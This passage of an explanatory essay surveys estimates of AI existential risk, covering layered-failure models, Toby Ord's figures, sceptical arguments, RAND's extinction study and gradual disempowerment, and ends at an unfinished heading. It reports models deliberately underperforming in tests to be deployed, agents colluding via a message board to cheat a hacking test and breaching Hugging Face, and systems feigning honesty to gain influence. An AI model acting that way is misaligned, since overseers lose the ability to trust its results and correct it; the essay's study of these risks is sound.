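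If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, even if it isn't kind. It could be interested only in mathematics, or leave to explore space. But companies are trying to build AI workers that promote the company's interests, which often conflict with other people's. Instrumental convergence could bring even an indifferent AI into conflict with humans. And if an AI did leave for space without hurting anyone, its makers would build another that was more useful to them.

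The last possibility is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI that is planning to destroy them. Human supervisors, lie detectors and off switches all fail occasionally, and over thousands of years even a very small risk adds up, as in Yampolskiy's argument. AI could help to make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall behind at times as new capabilities appear, and one such period might be enough for a catastrophe. Developers who made a system perfectly safe would also be tempted to build a more powerful one.

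### Multiplying the failures

In this model humanity is destroyed only if all four layers of protection fail. Each layer's probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed, so the probability of doom is the product of the four chances of failure. Cappelen and colleagues work through five imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
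| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Small disagreements about each layer soon become large ones about the total. The strong optimist considers each layer nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, and ends up with a chance of doom 6,561 times lower. Someone who gives every layer between 5% and 25% should put doom somewhere between 32% and 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower figure, which is a slip.)

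Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who is 80% sure that a plateau or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI still accepts a 20% chance that it arrives. To keep the risk below 5%, they must also be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would then save humanity. Given the problems with each, the three philosophers think this is a lot of confidence.

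This argument is a good reply to anyone who puts the chance of doom at one in ten thousand, but a much weaker reply to someone who puts it at 1%. If all four layers are equally reliable, each needs a 53% chance of working to bring the chance of doom down to 5%, and a 68% chance to bring it down to 1%. A person could reasonably hold either view. Because the argument covers a long horizon, someone could also consistently put the risk at 1% by 2070 and at well over 5% during the next few thousand years.

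### What 2025 and 2026 changed

Recent progress has most weakened the case for a technical plateau. One reason to expect a plateau was that language models learn by imitating human writing, which pulls them towards the human level but not beyond it. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, raised this possibility in a 2024 talk. In the podcast episode *Toby Ord - Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (November 2025), he described how developers had begun to get around this limit by adding reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This was helping models to pass the human level at some tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics.

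Programmers' opinions of AI changed quickly after that. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". In mathematics, an AI disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture by connecting two areas that nobody had known were related.

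Wiblin found that models still struggled with complicated real-world jobs, such as managing a café's staff, suppliers and paperwork. Trial and error is a poor way to learn such work. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord argued that an AI learning this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one. This might hold AI back for years, but it gives little reason to expect the barrier to last for thousands of years, as the survival story requires.

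The more a person was relying on a plateau, the more this should change their p(doom). If we remove that layer from the table, the strong optimist's estimate rises tenfold, to 0.1%, and the moderate optimist's doubles to 12.5%. The pessimist never expected a plateau, so their estimate rises only from 66% to 73%.

Carlsmith's first two premises, on feasibility and incentives, also look stronger than they did in 2021. In 2024 Ord took some comfort in language models not being inherently agents. A year later he said that reinforcement learning had made them more like agents again, which he found "quite sad". Raising feasibility to 90% and incentives to 95%, with Carlsmith's other 2021 numbers unchanged, would increase the overall probability from 5.1% to 8.4%. Any much larger increase would require higher numbers for the premises about alignment, accidents and escalation.

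The evidence on alignment is mixed. Carlsmith had been unsure how often an AI would pretend to be safe. Ord described tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, reasoned that somebody was probably assessing it. In some cases researchers told the model that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at a task, and it deliberately did badly. The tests show that models can reason their way to deception when given a motive, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use or whether they have long-term aims of their own.

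More encouragingly, language models are trained on an enormous amount of writing about human values, so developers no longer have to work out how to describe them to a machine, though they still have to make it care about them. Models also do much of their reasoning in ordinary language that people can read. Ord considers this extraordinarily lucky for oversight, and thinks research that gave up readable reasoning for better performance could be among the most harmful ever done.

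It is still unclear whether oversight will be good enough. AI companies plan to have AI do much of the safety work once it can automate research, but Wiblin, introducing an interview with Ajeya Cotra, points out that none of them has said what share of its AI labour it would commit to this. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That failure was survivable, but Yudkowsky warns that the first critical failure would not be.

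The prospects for a ban are just as uncertain. Ord thinks an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence is more plausible than most people assume, because the danger will become easier to see as AI improves. Many people doubt that either country could check whether the other was complying, but Ord replies that few of them have spent even a day on the problem. During the Cold War, the two superpowers eventually thought of sawing bombers in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them.

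### Toby Ord's one in ten

One of the best-known estimates in this range comes from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which gave unaligned AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. This was the largest of the individual risks he discussed. He put engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and climate change and nuclear war at one in a thousand each. His estimate for all existential risks together was one in six this century, as 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* reports.

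Ord started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there was about an even chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within the century, rather than multiplying a list of premises. His overall estimate of one in ten therefore implies a risk of about one in five if such AI arrives. He also assumed that people would make serious efforts to reduce the danger, and his estimate would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that they would carry on as they were.

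*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that Ord warned readers his figures were meant to show only the right order of magnitude. He thought each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3% to 30%.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given in February 2024, Ord restated his estimate of one in ten and said that none of his estimates had "moved that far". He thought the switch to language models had both good and bad effects. Competition had become more dangerous because the race now involved some of the world's largest companies, and he worried that they understood the risks less well than the AI labs did. But governments had begun to take the problem seriously, and in late 2023, 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

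By November 2025 Ord considered the case for existential risk "certainly less speculative" than when he wrote the book, though he still thought progress might stall or alignment might be fairly easy. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, meaning AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range ran from about three years away to more than a hundred.

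If that range leaves slightly more than a 10% chance at its far end, Ord now puts the chance of such AI within the century at somewhat under 90%, up from 50% in 2020. Multiplying this by his old one in five would make the overall risk about 17%. The calculation is only suggestive, because the two definitions of AI differ and Ord may have changed his mind about the one in five. Still, 17% is well within the margin he allowed for his original estimate.

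Ord also thinks it is unlikely but credible that AI improving AI will cause an explosion in capabilities. Even a temporary acceleration worries him, because safety research might not keep up, a misaligned model could pass its aims on to the successor it helped design, and a sudden jump could leave no time for warning shots.

He wants a moratorium on superintelligence, to be lifted only if society finds a compelling case for doing so. His argument doesn't depend on the risk being as high as one in ten. He points out that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War.

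## The case for a low risk

Many people think the risk from AI is 1% or lower, for different reasons. Some expect even very capable AI to gain power slowly. Others doubt that runaway self-improvement is possible, that AI has drives that would set it against people, or that anything could kill every human. These doubts lower different parts of an estimate, and the events of 2026 have weakened some much more than others.

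Optimists and pessimists about AI often agree about the present. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. One comparison was between Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning who considers the catastrophic risks overstated. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but they disagreed about how fast capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

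### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that intelligence turns into power slowly. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

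*AI as Normal Technology* divides the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of law firms. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Each stage can take a long time. Factories didn't gain much from electricity until almost forty years after Edison's first generating station, because their owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work. Narayanan adds, in slides with the same title as the paper, that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it will be useful.

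The essay also distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but they are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. AI is another such tool, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect people who use AI to keep up with AI acting alone. They doubt that AI will do much better than trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also expect companies to try a system in less important jobs before trusting it with important ones, which would give people a chance to notice bad behaviour.

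LeCun gives another reason to think the risk is low. He expects AI breakthroughs to spread so quickly through the industry that nobody keeps a decisive lead. Breakthroughs can spread quickly between AI companies even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, they spread slowly through the rest of the economy. LeCun also expects people's own AI assistants to filter out other AIs' attempts to manipulate them, much as spam filters block junk email.

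*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make it continuous with earlier technologies. AI can do some of the work of adapting a business to use it, whereas electric motors couldn't help redesign factories. It can also affect organizations that haven't chosen to use it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. And slow adoption by hospitals and law firms offers little protection if a dangerous system emerges inside the company that builds it.

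Some sceptics think people would still have plenty of chances to stop such a system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "checkpoints" argument. It holds that a dangerous superintelligence would need people to build it, supply it with energy and chips, automate the economy, give it access to weapons and fail to switch it off, and that people could intervene at each point. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* that the simple solution to an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one."

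Swoboda and colleagues think that relying on the later checkpoints underestimates a superintelligence, which could earn money, hack its way to resources and copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. The argument is also too weak to support a low p(doom), because it shows only that people could prevent a catastrophe, not that they probably would.

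The view that AI is a normal technology mostly lowers estimates of catastrophe in the near term. If AI takes forty years to spread through the economy, a takeover by 2030 becomes much less likely, but a loss of control by 2100 might not. Slow diffusion could still leave people dependent on AI for nearly everything.

This view never depended on AI being weak, so better models don't refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who came to agree with them because of GPT-5's disappointing launch might not have understood the thesis. A better test of the view is whether AI agents start to gain money, access and influence faster than institutions can respond.

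### Runaway self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, so the first would be the last invention humans needed to make. Many accounts of sudden takeover rely on this repeated improvement because it would leave people very little time to react.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such growth is unlikely to last long enough. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall on a single slow step, such as running experiments or building chip factories. Large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. Thorstad thinks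 that anyone who predicts a long period of accelerating growth needs strong evidence that none of these obstacles will stop it.

Self-improvement accelerates only if AI's research speed grows faster than the amount of research each new generation requires. Suppose each generation of AI takes twice as much research to build as the one before. If each generation also does research three times as fast as the last, it finishes its successor in two-thirds of the time. If the first step takes a year, the process would get through any number of generations within three years. But if each generation is only one and a half times as fast, every step takes a third longer than the previous one, and progress slows down. Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find is a reason to expect the second case, though it can't rule out the first.

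In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts that AI could keep improving itself on its own. He accepts that AI can already improve parts of its own machinery. AlphaEvolve, for example, generates changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. But he compares sustained self-improvement to creating life in the laboratory. Chemists have made many of the components of a cell, yet after seventy years they can't get them to sustain one another. A self-improving AI would have to go further and keep increasing its ability to improve.

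Klainerman also thinks that the greatest advances in science came from new concepts, which a system can't find by getting better at a fixed task. "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" he asks. He doesn't think impressive proofs settle whether a system can find such concepts. In the nineteenth century Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but Évariste Galois explained why, with a theory that transformed algebra. Klainerman expects major improvements in AI to keep coming from humans for the foreseeable future.

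AI could be dangerous without meeting the standard set by the analogy with artificial life. A laboratory cell counts as a success only if it survives without the chemists, but AI companies will keep supplying their systems with chips, electricity and human supervisors. AI research could speed up enormously while people are still involved. It may also need few ideas on the scale of Galois's, since much of it is trying many variations and keeping whatever scores best.

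AI already does a substantial share of this research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because of the bottlenecks Thorstad describes. If AI finishes a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, then

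speed of research = 1 / (1 − *s*)

If AI's share of the work were 26%, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Bottlenecks therefore limit the speed-up a good deal now, but they would limit it much less if AI's share keeps rising and no task remains that only humans can do.

Some sceptics argued more simply that progress in AI was running out. In 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* found no sign that language models were still improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023. Its evidence included OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which still made up answers in about 37% of cases on one measure. AI has since passed the limits this argument relied on. In September 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, with as many as 10,000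 agents working together.

Two days after that announcement, the computer scientist Cal Newport still maintained in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that "we have no idea how to create" superintelligent machines, and that larger language models would not be nearly enough. He dismissed self-improvement as an idea that futurists had repeated since the 1960s, but the age of the idea is no evidence against it. He may be right that several key innovations are missing, though AI companies are now asking their systems to help find them.

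Much of the risk remains even if runaway self-improvement is impossible. MIRI's conclusion requires only that AI eventually surpasses humans, and Carlsmith's doesn't even require that. Slower progress makes a sudden takeover less likely and gives people more time to learn from accidents. That should lower risk estimates mainly among people who expect that time to be used well.

### Does AI want anything?

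LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans have both because our ancestors had to compete to survive. In their view, an AI that didn't evolve this way could be extremely intelligent without wanting power or caring whether it survived. Critics usually reply that an AI could seek power and try to keep running even without a survival instinct, because doing so would help it achieve almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

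That reply assumes the AI has lasting goals. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers can largely decide what those goals are. Parents and teachers instil values in children without access to their brains, and developers have the advantage of being able to inspect and adjust every number in a neural network. Pope has also criticised the comparison with evolution, because natural selection could change people's genes but couldn't correct what they learned during their lives, while gradient descent changes the network itself. Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%.

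Access to every number in a network is less useful as long as nobody can read the network's goals from them. Belrose and Pope have a stronger argument against the claim that training produces almost random goals, since language models do learn a great deal about human values.

Some sceptics deny that AI has wants. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, used this as his main argument in a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes debates like this one as having layers. The bottom layer contains the objections people think of when they first hear about the issue, the next contains the usual replies, and so on. Gowers now places his own earlier arguments in the bottom layer. He doesn't claim to know how large the risk is, but he wants people who dismiss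 it to find out how others have answered their objections.

Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, summarises the way Gowers now breaks down the risk:

P(doom) = P(AI has wants) × P(it wants to kill us, if it has wants) × P(it can do so, if it wants to)

Gowers puts the first factor at "basically 100%". He defines wants as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", whether or not the AI feels anything. People use the word in much the same way when they say a cat scratching at the door wants to come in. Under this definition, people can test whether an AI has wants by observing its behaviour.

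Gowers's evidence includes the Hugging Face incident, which Cheung recounts from an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking ability. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One discovered that it could leave messages for the others and asked them for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used the resulting message board, and within hours they could produce the answer to any task.

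The incident shows that AI systems can pursue aims their makers didn't intend, but it doesn't show that they aim to harm people, since the agents were trying to pass a test. Someone who raises the first factor from 10% to 100% should raise their overall estimate tenfold, if they leave the other two factors unchanged. Someone who already put the first factor at 100% learns much less from the incident about the danger of extinction.

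A stronger version of the no-drives argument is that AI systems may have wants, but only ones that end with the task. An agent that cares about nothing beyond its current task has little reason to spend years planning a takeover. However, companies are trying to build systems that can run long projects, and the agents' behaviour in July shows how persistence on a task can lead to unwanted behaviour beyond it.

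If AI systems lacked dangerous wants, extinction and disempowerment through an AI takeover would both be less likely. The argument does not apply to the risk that people would use an obedient AI to seize power or build weapons.

### Killing everyone

A separate reason for a low estimate is that humans are hard to wipe out. They number more than eight billion, live almost everywhere and can adapt. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to reach nearly everyone in every environment and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time.

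The research organisation RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether AI could cause human extinction, but doesn't estimate the probability. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one. They assumed that the AI was trying to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They didn't count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

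The team studied three threats that people commonly regard as existential:

| Threat | Could it kill everyone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads | People are too numerous and too widely spread, and some farmland would escape the fallout |
| Engineered pandemics | Plausibly | Extremely high lethality seems possible, but isolated communities would be hard to reach |
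| Changes to the climate | Not through ordinary warming, but possibly with much more powerful greenhouse gases | People could move towards the poles, unless the planet became too hot everywhere |

The team found extinction hard to bring about because even a tiny fraction of the world's population is a large number of people. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species.

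The team concluded that an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that could bring it about, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally, and concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all. Even so, he opposes stopping AI development, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits.

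Existing systems fall well short of these requirements. Scribner reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Companies are working hard on long-term planning, so the limits of existing systems support a low estimate for this year more than for this century.

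The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns for more attention to existential risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that a superintelligence might use methods that RAND's researchers had not thought of. Its more important point was that a conqueror rarely has to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to bring about extinction.

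The comparison with Rotterdam has a weakness, since the Dutch surrendered expecting that most of them would live. People who thought an AI meant to exterminate them would have less reason to surrender. But an AI could hide that intention, or might not have it when it took over.

RAND's findings therefore lower the chance of extinction much more than the chance of a takeover. The person from earlier who gives takeover a 40% chance and thinks a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction puts the overall risk of extinction at 10%. If RAND's study persuaded them that only one takeover in twenty would lead to extinction, that estimate would fall to 2%, but their estimate of the chance that humanity loses control of its future would still be 40%.

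Even a fall of that size might be too large. In Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, most of the extinction risk after a takeover comes from industrial expansion, not from an AI that sets out to kill people. RAND's first requirement, an objective of extinction, doesn't apply to that scenario. The climate case gives the scenario some support, because it suggests that large enough changes to the planet could leave people with nowhere to live.

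### A thousand years of false alarms

Many people are sceptical simply because others have predicted the end of the world so often. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) begins with England in 1009, when King Æthelred responded to a Viking army by organising three days of national prayer. Five years later, after Æthelred had fled to Normandy, the Archbishop of York told his listeners that the world was "nearing the end".

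The usual reply is that any prediction of human extinction in the historical record was bound to be wrong, whether the risk was large or small, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Some philosophers conclude that our survival is no evidence about the size of past risks. If it does count as ordinary evidence, it is evidence against those particular fears. With a hundred independent 10% risks of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so most of the old prophecies probably never deserved a 10% chance. But this provides very little evidence about a technology that didn't exist when people made those predictions.

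Predictions of smaller disasters are a fairer test of pessimists, since survivors can record whether the disasters happened. The pessimists' record on these predictions is mixed. The archbishop was wrong about the end of the world, but he had good reason to fear for the kingdom, which the Danish prince Cnut conquered in 1016.

Some recent predictions also give dates. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario whose co-authors include the blogger Scott Alexander. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI makes the world rich and then exterminates humanity. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, pointed out in November that 2027, the authors' most likely year when they published, was about six weeks away. But the scenario places the extermination in mid-2030, and the authors' median dates were somewhat later than 2027. An uneventful 2027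 would count against their timing but only slightly against Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three.

The appeal to past failures works best when the people sounding the alarm have no new evidence. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), the mathematician Ben Green answers the question "haven't we heard this before?" on behalf of 42 mathematicians who had written to the society's president. He says they can see the speed of AI's progress in their own field, without relying on AI companies. This is good evidence about capabilities, though mathematicians have no special insight into whether AI will turn against people.

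Other critics suspect that talk of extinction serves AI companies by distracting people from existing harms, such as biased systems and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this. Politicians have continued to pass laws on issues such as deepfakes, and interest in the ethics of current AI has held steady or grown. The argument is also about where attention should go, and even if the companies do benefit from the fear of extinction, that doesn't change its probability.

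A related argument is that AI becomes dangerous only when people are careless, greedy or malicious, so governments should tackle those failings and can largely ignore speculation about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that every possible AI catastrophe would result from human failings, unless we define failings so broadly that the claim becomes trivial. They add that people may be unable to overcome their limitations well enough to manage the risk.

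Some critics who make this argument expect existing problems to worsen gradually into a disaster, even without superintelligence. That is a reason to give less weight to sudden takeover, but an estimate of catastrophe also has to include this slower route.

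## Slow loss of human control without a takeover

Humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI ever tries to seize power. People might keep handing work and decisions to AI because each handover is convenient or profitable, until they can no longer change society's direction. The change would be too gradual for anyone to say when control was lost. Someone who expects this can agree with the sceptics that a sudden takeover is unlikely and still have a high p(doom).

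### Getting what we measure

Paul Christiano gave an influential early account of this scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected trouble to start with AI pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and thought the usual picture of a malicious AI catching its creators by surprise was probably wrong.

Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it improves persuasion much faster than it improves advice. Suppose you want Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many forms of persuasion and keep the ones that work. But trial and error is of little use for helping Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the result and try again.

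Christiano expects this to make society's measures of success diverge from what people care about. Police forces would reduce reported crime by hiding their failures and discouraging complaints. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who tried to change the world with their money would be surrounded by advisers who misled them into thinking they had succeeded.

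In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people would notice some of the problems and for a while would respond with better measures and new rules. But as society became more complicated, designing those measures and rules would also become too hard for human reasoning. AI would take over that work, and people would again have to judge the results by something they could measure. A country that slowed its use of AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Experts would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong, partly because most people really would be getting richer.

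### Failing together

The same essay describes a more violent ending. Training tries out vast numbers of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. Some of these might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and those systems would score well too, since pleasing the trainers is a good way to gain influence. Developers who gave more power to systems that seemed honest would be rewarding the appearance of honesty. Christiano didn't know how common influence-seeking systems would be, but he found it very plausible that they would appear by default.

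These systems would behave well for as long as society could recover from their misbehaviour. Once society depended too heavily on automation to recover, they would have less reason to cooperate. A war or a serious cyberattack might then cause a few automated systems to fail, which would put others in conditions they had never met in training and cause more failures. Rebuilding would be harder than it usually is after an accident, because people would have to do it among capable systems competing for whatever was left. The systems wouldn't need a prior agreement to act this way, because the crisis would change all their incentives at once.

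Humans could also lose control quietly. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that nobody carried it out. There might be no warning beforehand, because Christiano suggests that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

Both endings assume that developers have failed to solve intent alignment, Christiano's term for getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. A later account drops most of that assumption.

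### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture survives only if people pass it on. An institution that treats people badly enough starts to lose the labour, money or loyalty it needs. This protection is easy to overlook because no large institution has ever managed without people.

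People could lose control to AI one job at a time. When an AI does a job better or more cheaply than a person, competition pushes organisations to use it. An organisation that does so has less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content, and the people it has replaced can no longer pressure it by striking. AI would also help institutions that already profit from harming people, such as makers of addictive apps, do so more efficiently.

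In the economy, wages would fall and people would account for a shrinking share of spending. Production would increasingly serve AI-run companies that trade with one another. In politics, officials would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and later let the systems carry out the laws.

Until now, culture has depended on people to produce and spread ideas, so a movement that left its followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them. If AI systems can produce and spread ideas themselves, an ideology could flourish even if it was terrible for people.

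Normally each of these systems helps correct the others. Voters can make governments restrain companies, and people with money of their own can pay for newspapers and opposition parties. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would weaken all of these checks at about the same time. Companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on changing the law, the new laws could speed up automation, and media written by AI could persuade voters that these changes were good. In the extreme case, people would control so few resources that they could not reliably feed themselves.

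### A state that lives on AI taxes

Taxation illustrates how people could gradually lose control without anyone wishing them harm. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending and 20% from companies, a policy that makes people 10% poorer costs it about 8% of its revenue, so the finance ministry will object. If AI does most of the work and taxes on AI companies provide 90% of the revenue, the same policy costs only 1%, while a safety rule that shrinks those companies by a tenth costs 9%.

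The percentages are invented, but any large shift in the source of revenue has this effect. Spending on schools, which used to pay for itself partly through the taxes of educated workers, becomes a pure expense. If machines also do the work of the police and the army, the government no longer needs people willing to obey it. Citizens can still vote, but most of them now live on payments funded by taxes on the AI companies, so they would lose income if they voted to restrain those companies.

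Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, countries that live on income from oil or other resources and have little need to tax their citizens' work. Their governments often have less reason to listen to the public. The comparison is better evidence that governments would feel less pressure to listen than it is of how much influence citizens would end up losing. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But even the richest oil state still needs human officials and soldiers, and a fully automated state would not.

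### The production web

In the economy, the process could end with companies that no longer need people as workers or customers. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies by who is accountable, and includes a story of how this might happen without anyone in particular being accountable. A small real example of this type of harm is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage.

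In the story, software that helps managers make decisions turns out to be able to do nearly all of their work. Fully automated companies can make deals faster, so they prefer to deal with each other. Firms that insist on keeping human workers can't match their prices. Goods become cheap, living standards rise in almost every country, and many people who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire.

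Eventually automated companies in mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need. Critch and Russell call this closed loop a "production web". The companies pursue a vague mixture of profit, size and status, which their software learned by imitating human executives, and they have no commercial reason to look after people. By the time everyone agrees that the web is harmful, people depend on it for their basic needs. It keeps using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen while people argue about how to shut it down. If they do shut it down, they face decades of hardship and perhaps famine.

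Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and then have to defend the trees.

The least certain step is people's failure to agree on when to slow down. Automation would have made nearly everyone better off for years, so there would be no obvious moment to stop. But governments regulate other profitable industries, and Critch and Russell cite the control of food and medicines in the United States as a precedent. A complete production web would also require an enormous amount of visible construction, which should give people more time to react than a secret plot would.

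### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), separates "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, from "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, smaller harms wear down society's ability to cope until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligence whose influence grows unchecked and reaches every part of society. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many ordinary AI systems that each damage only part of society, and these harms then interact. For instance, unemployment could make people angrier, and fake news could turn that anger against the institutions that might have helped them.

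Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and forged video has made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

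Unlike the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, this ends in obvious ruin. A gradually disempowered society might look peaceful and prosperous throughout.

One objection is that humanity has recovered from every past collapse of a civilisation. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, which it must be to count as existential.

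The distinction between a single event and a gradual loss of control affects how to read other people's estimates. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes a combination of events that is merely bad in total. On a strict reading, Ord's one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI may leave out much of the risk described in this section.

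### Would aligned AIs warn their users?

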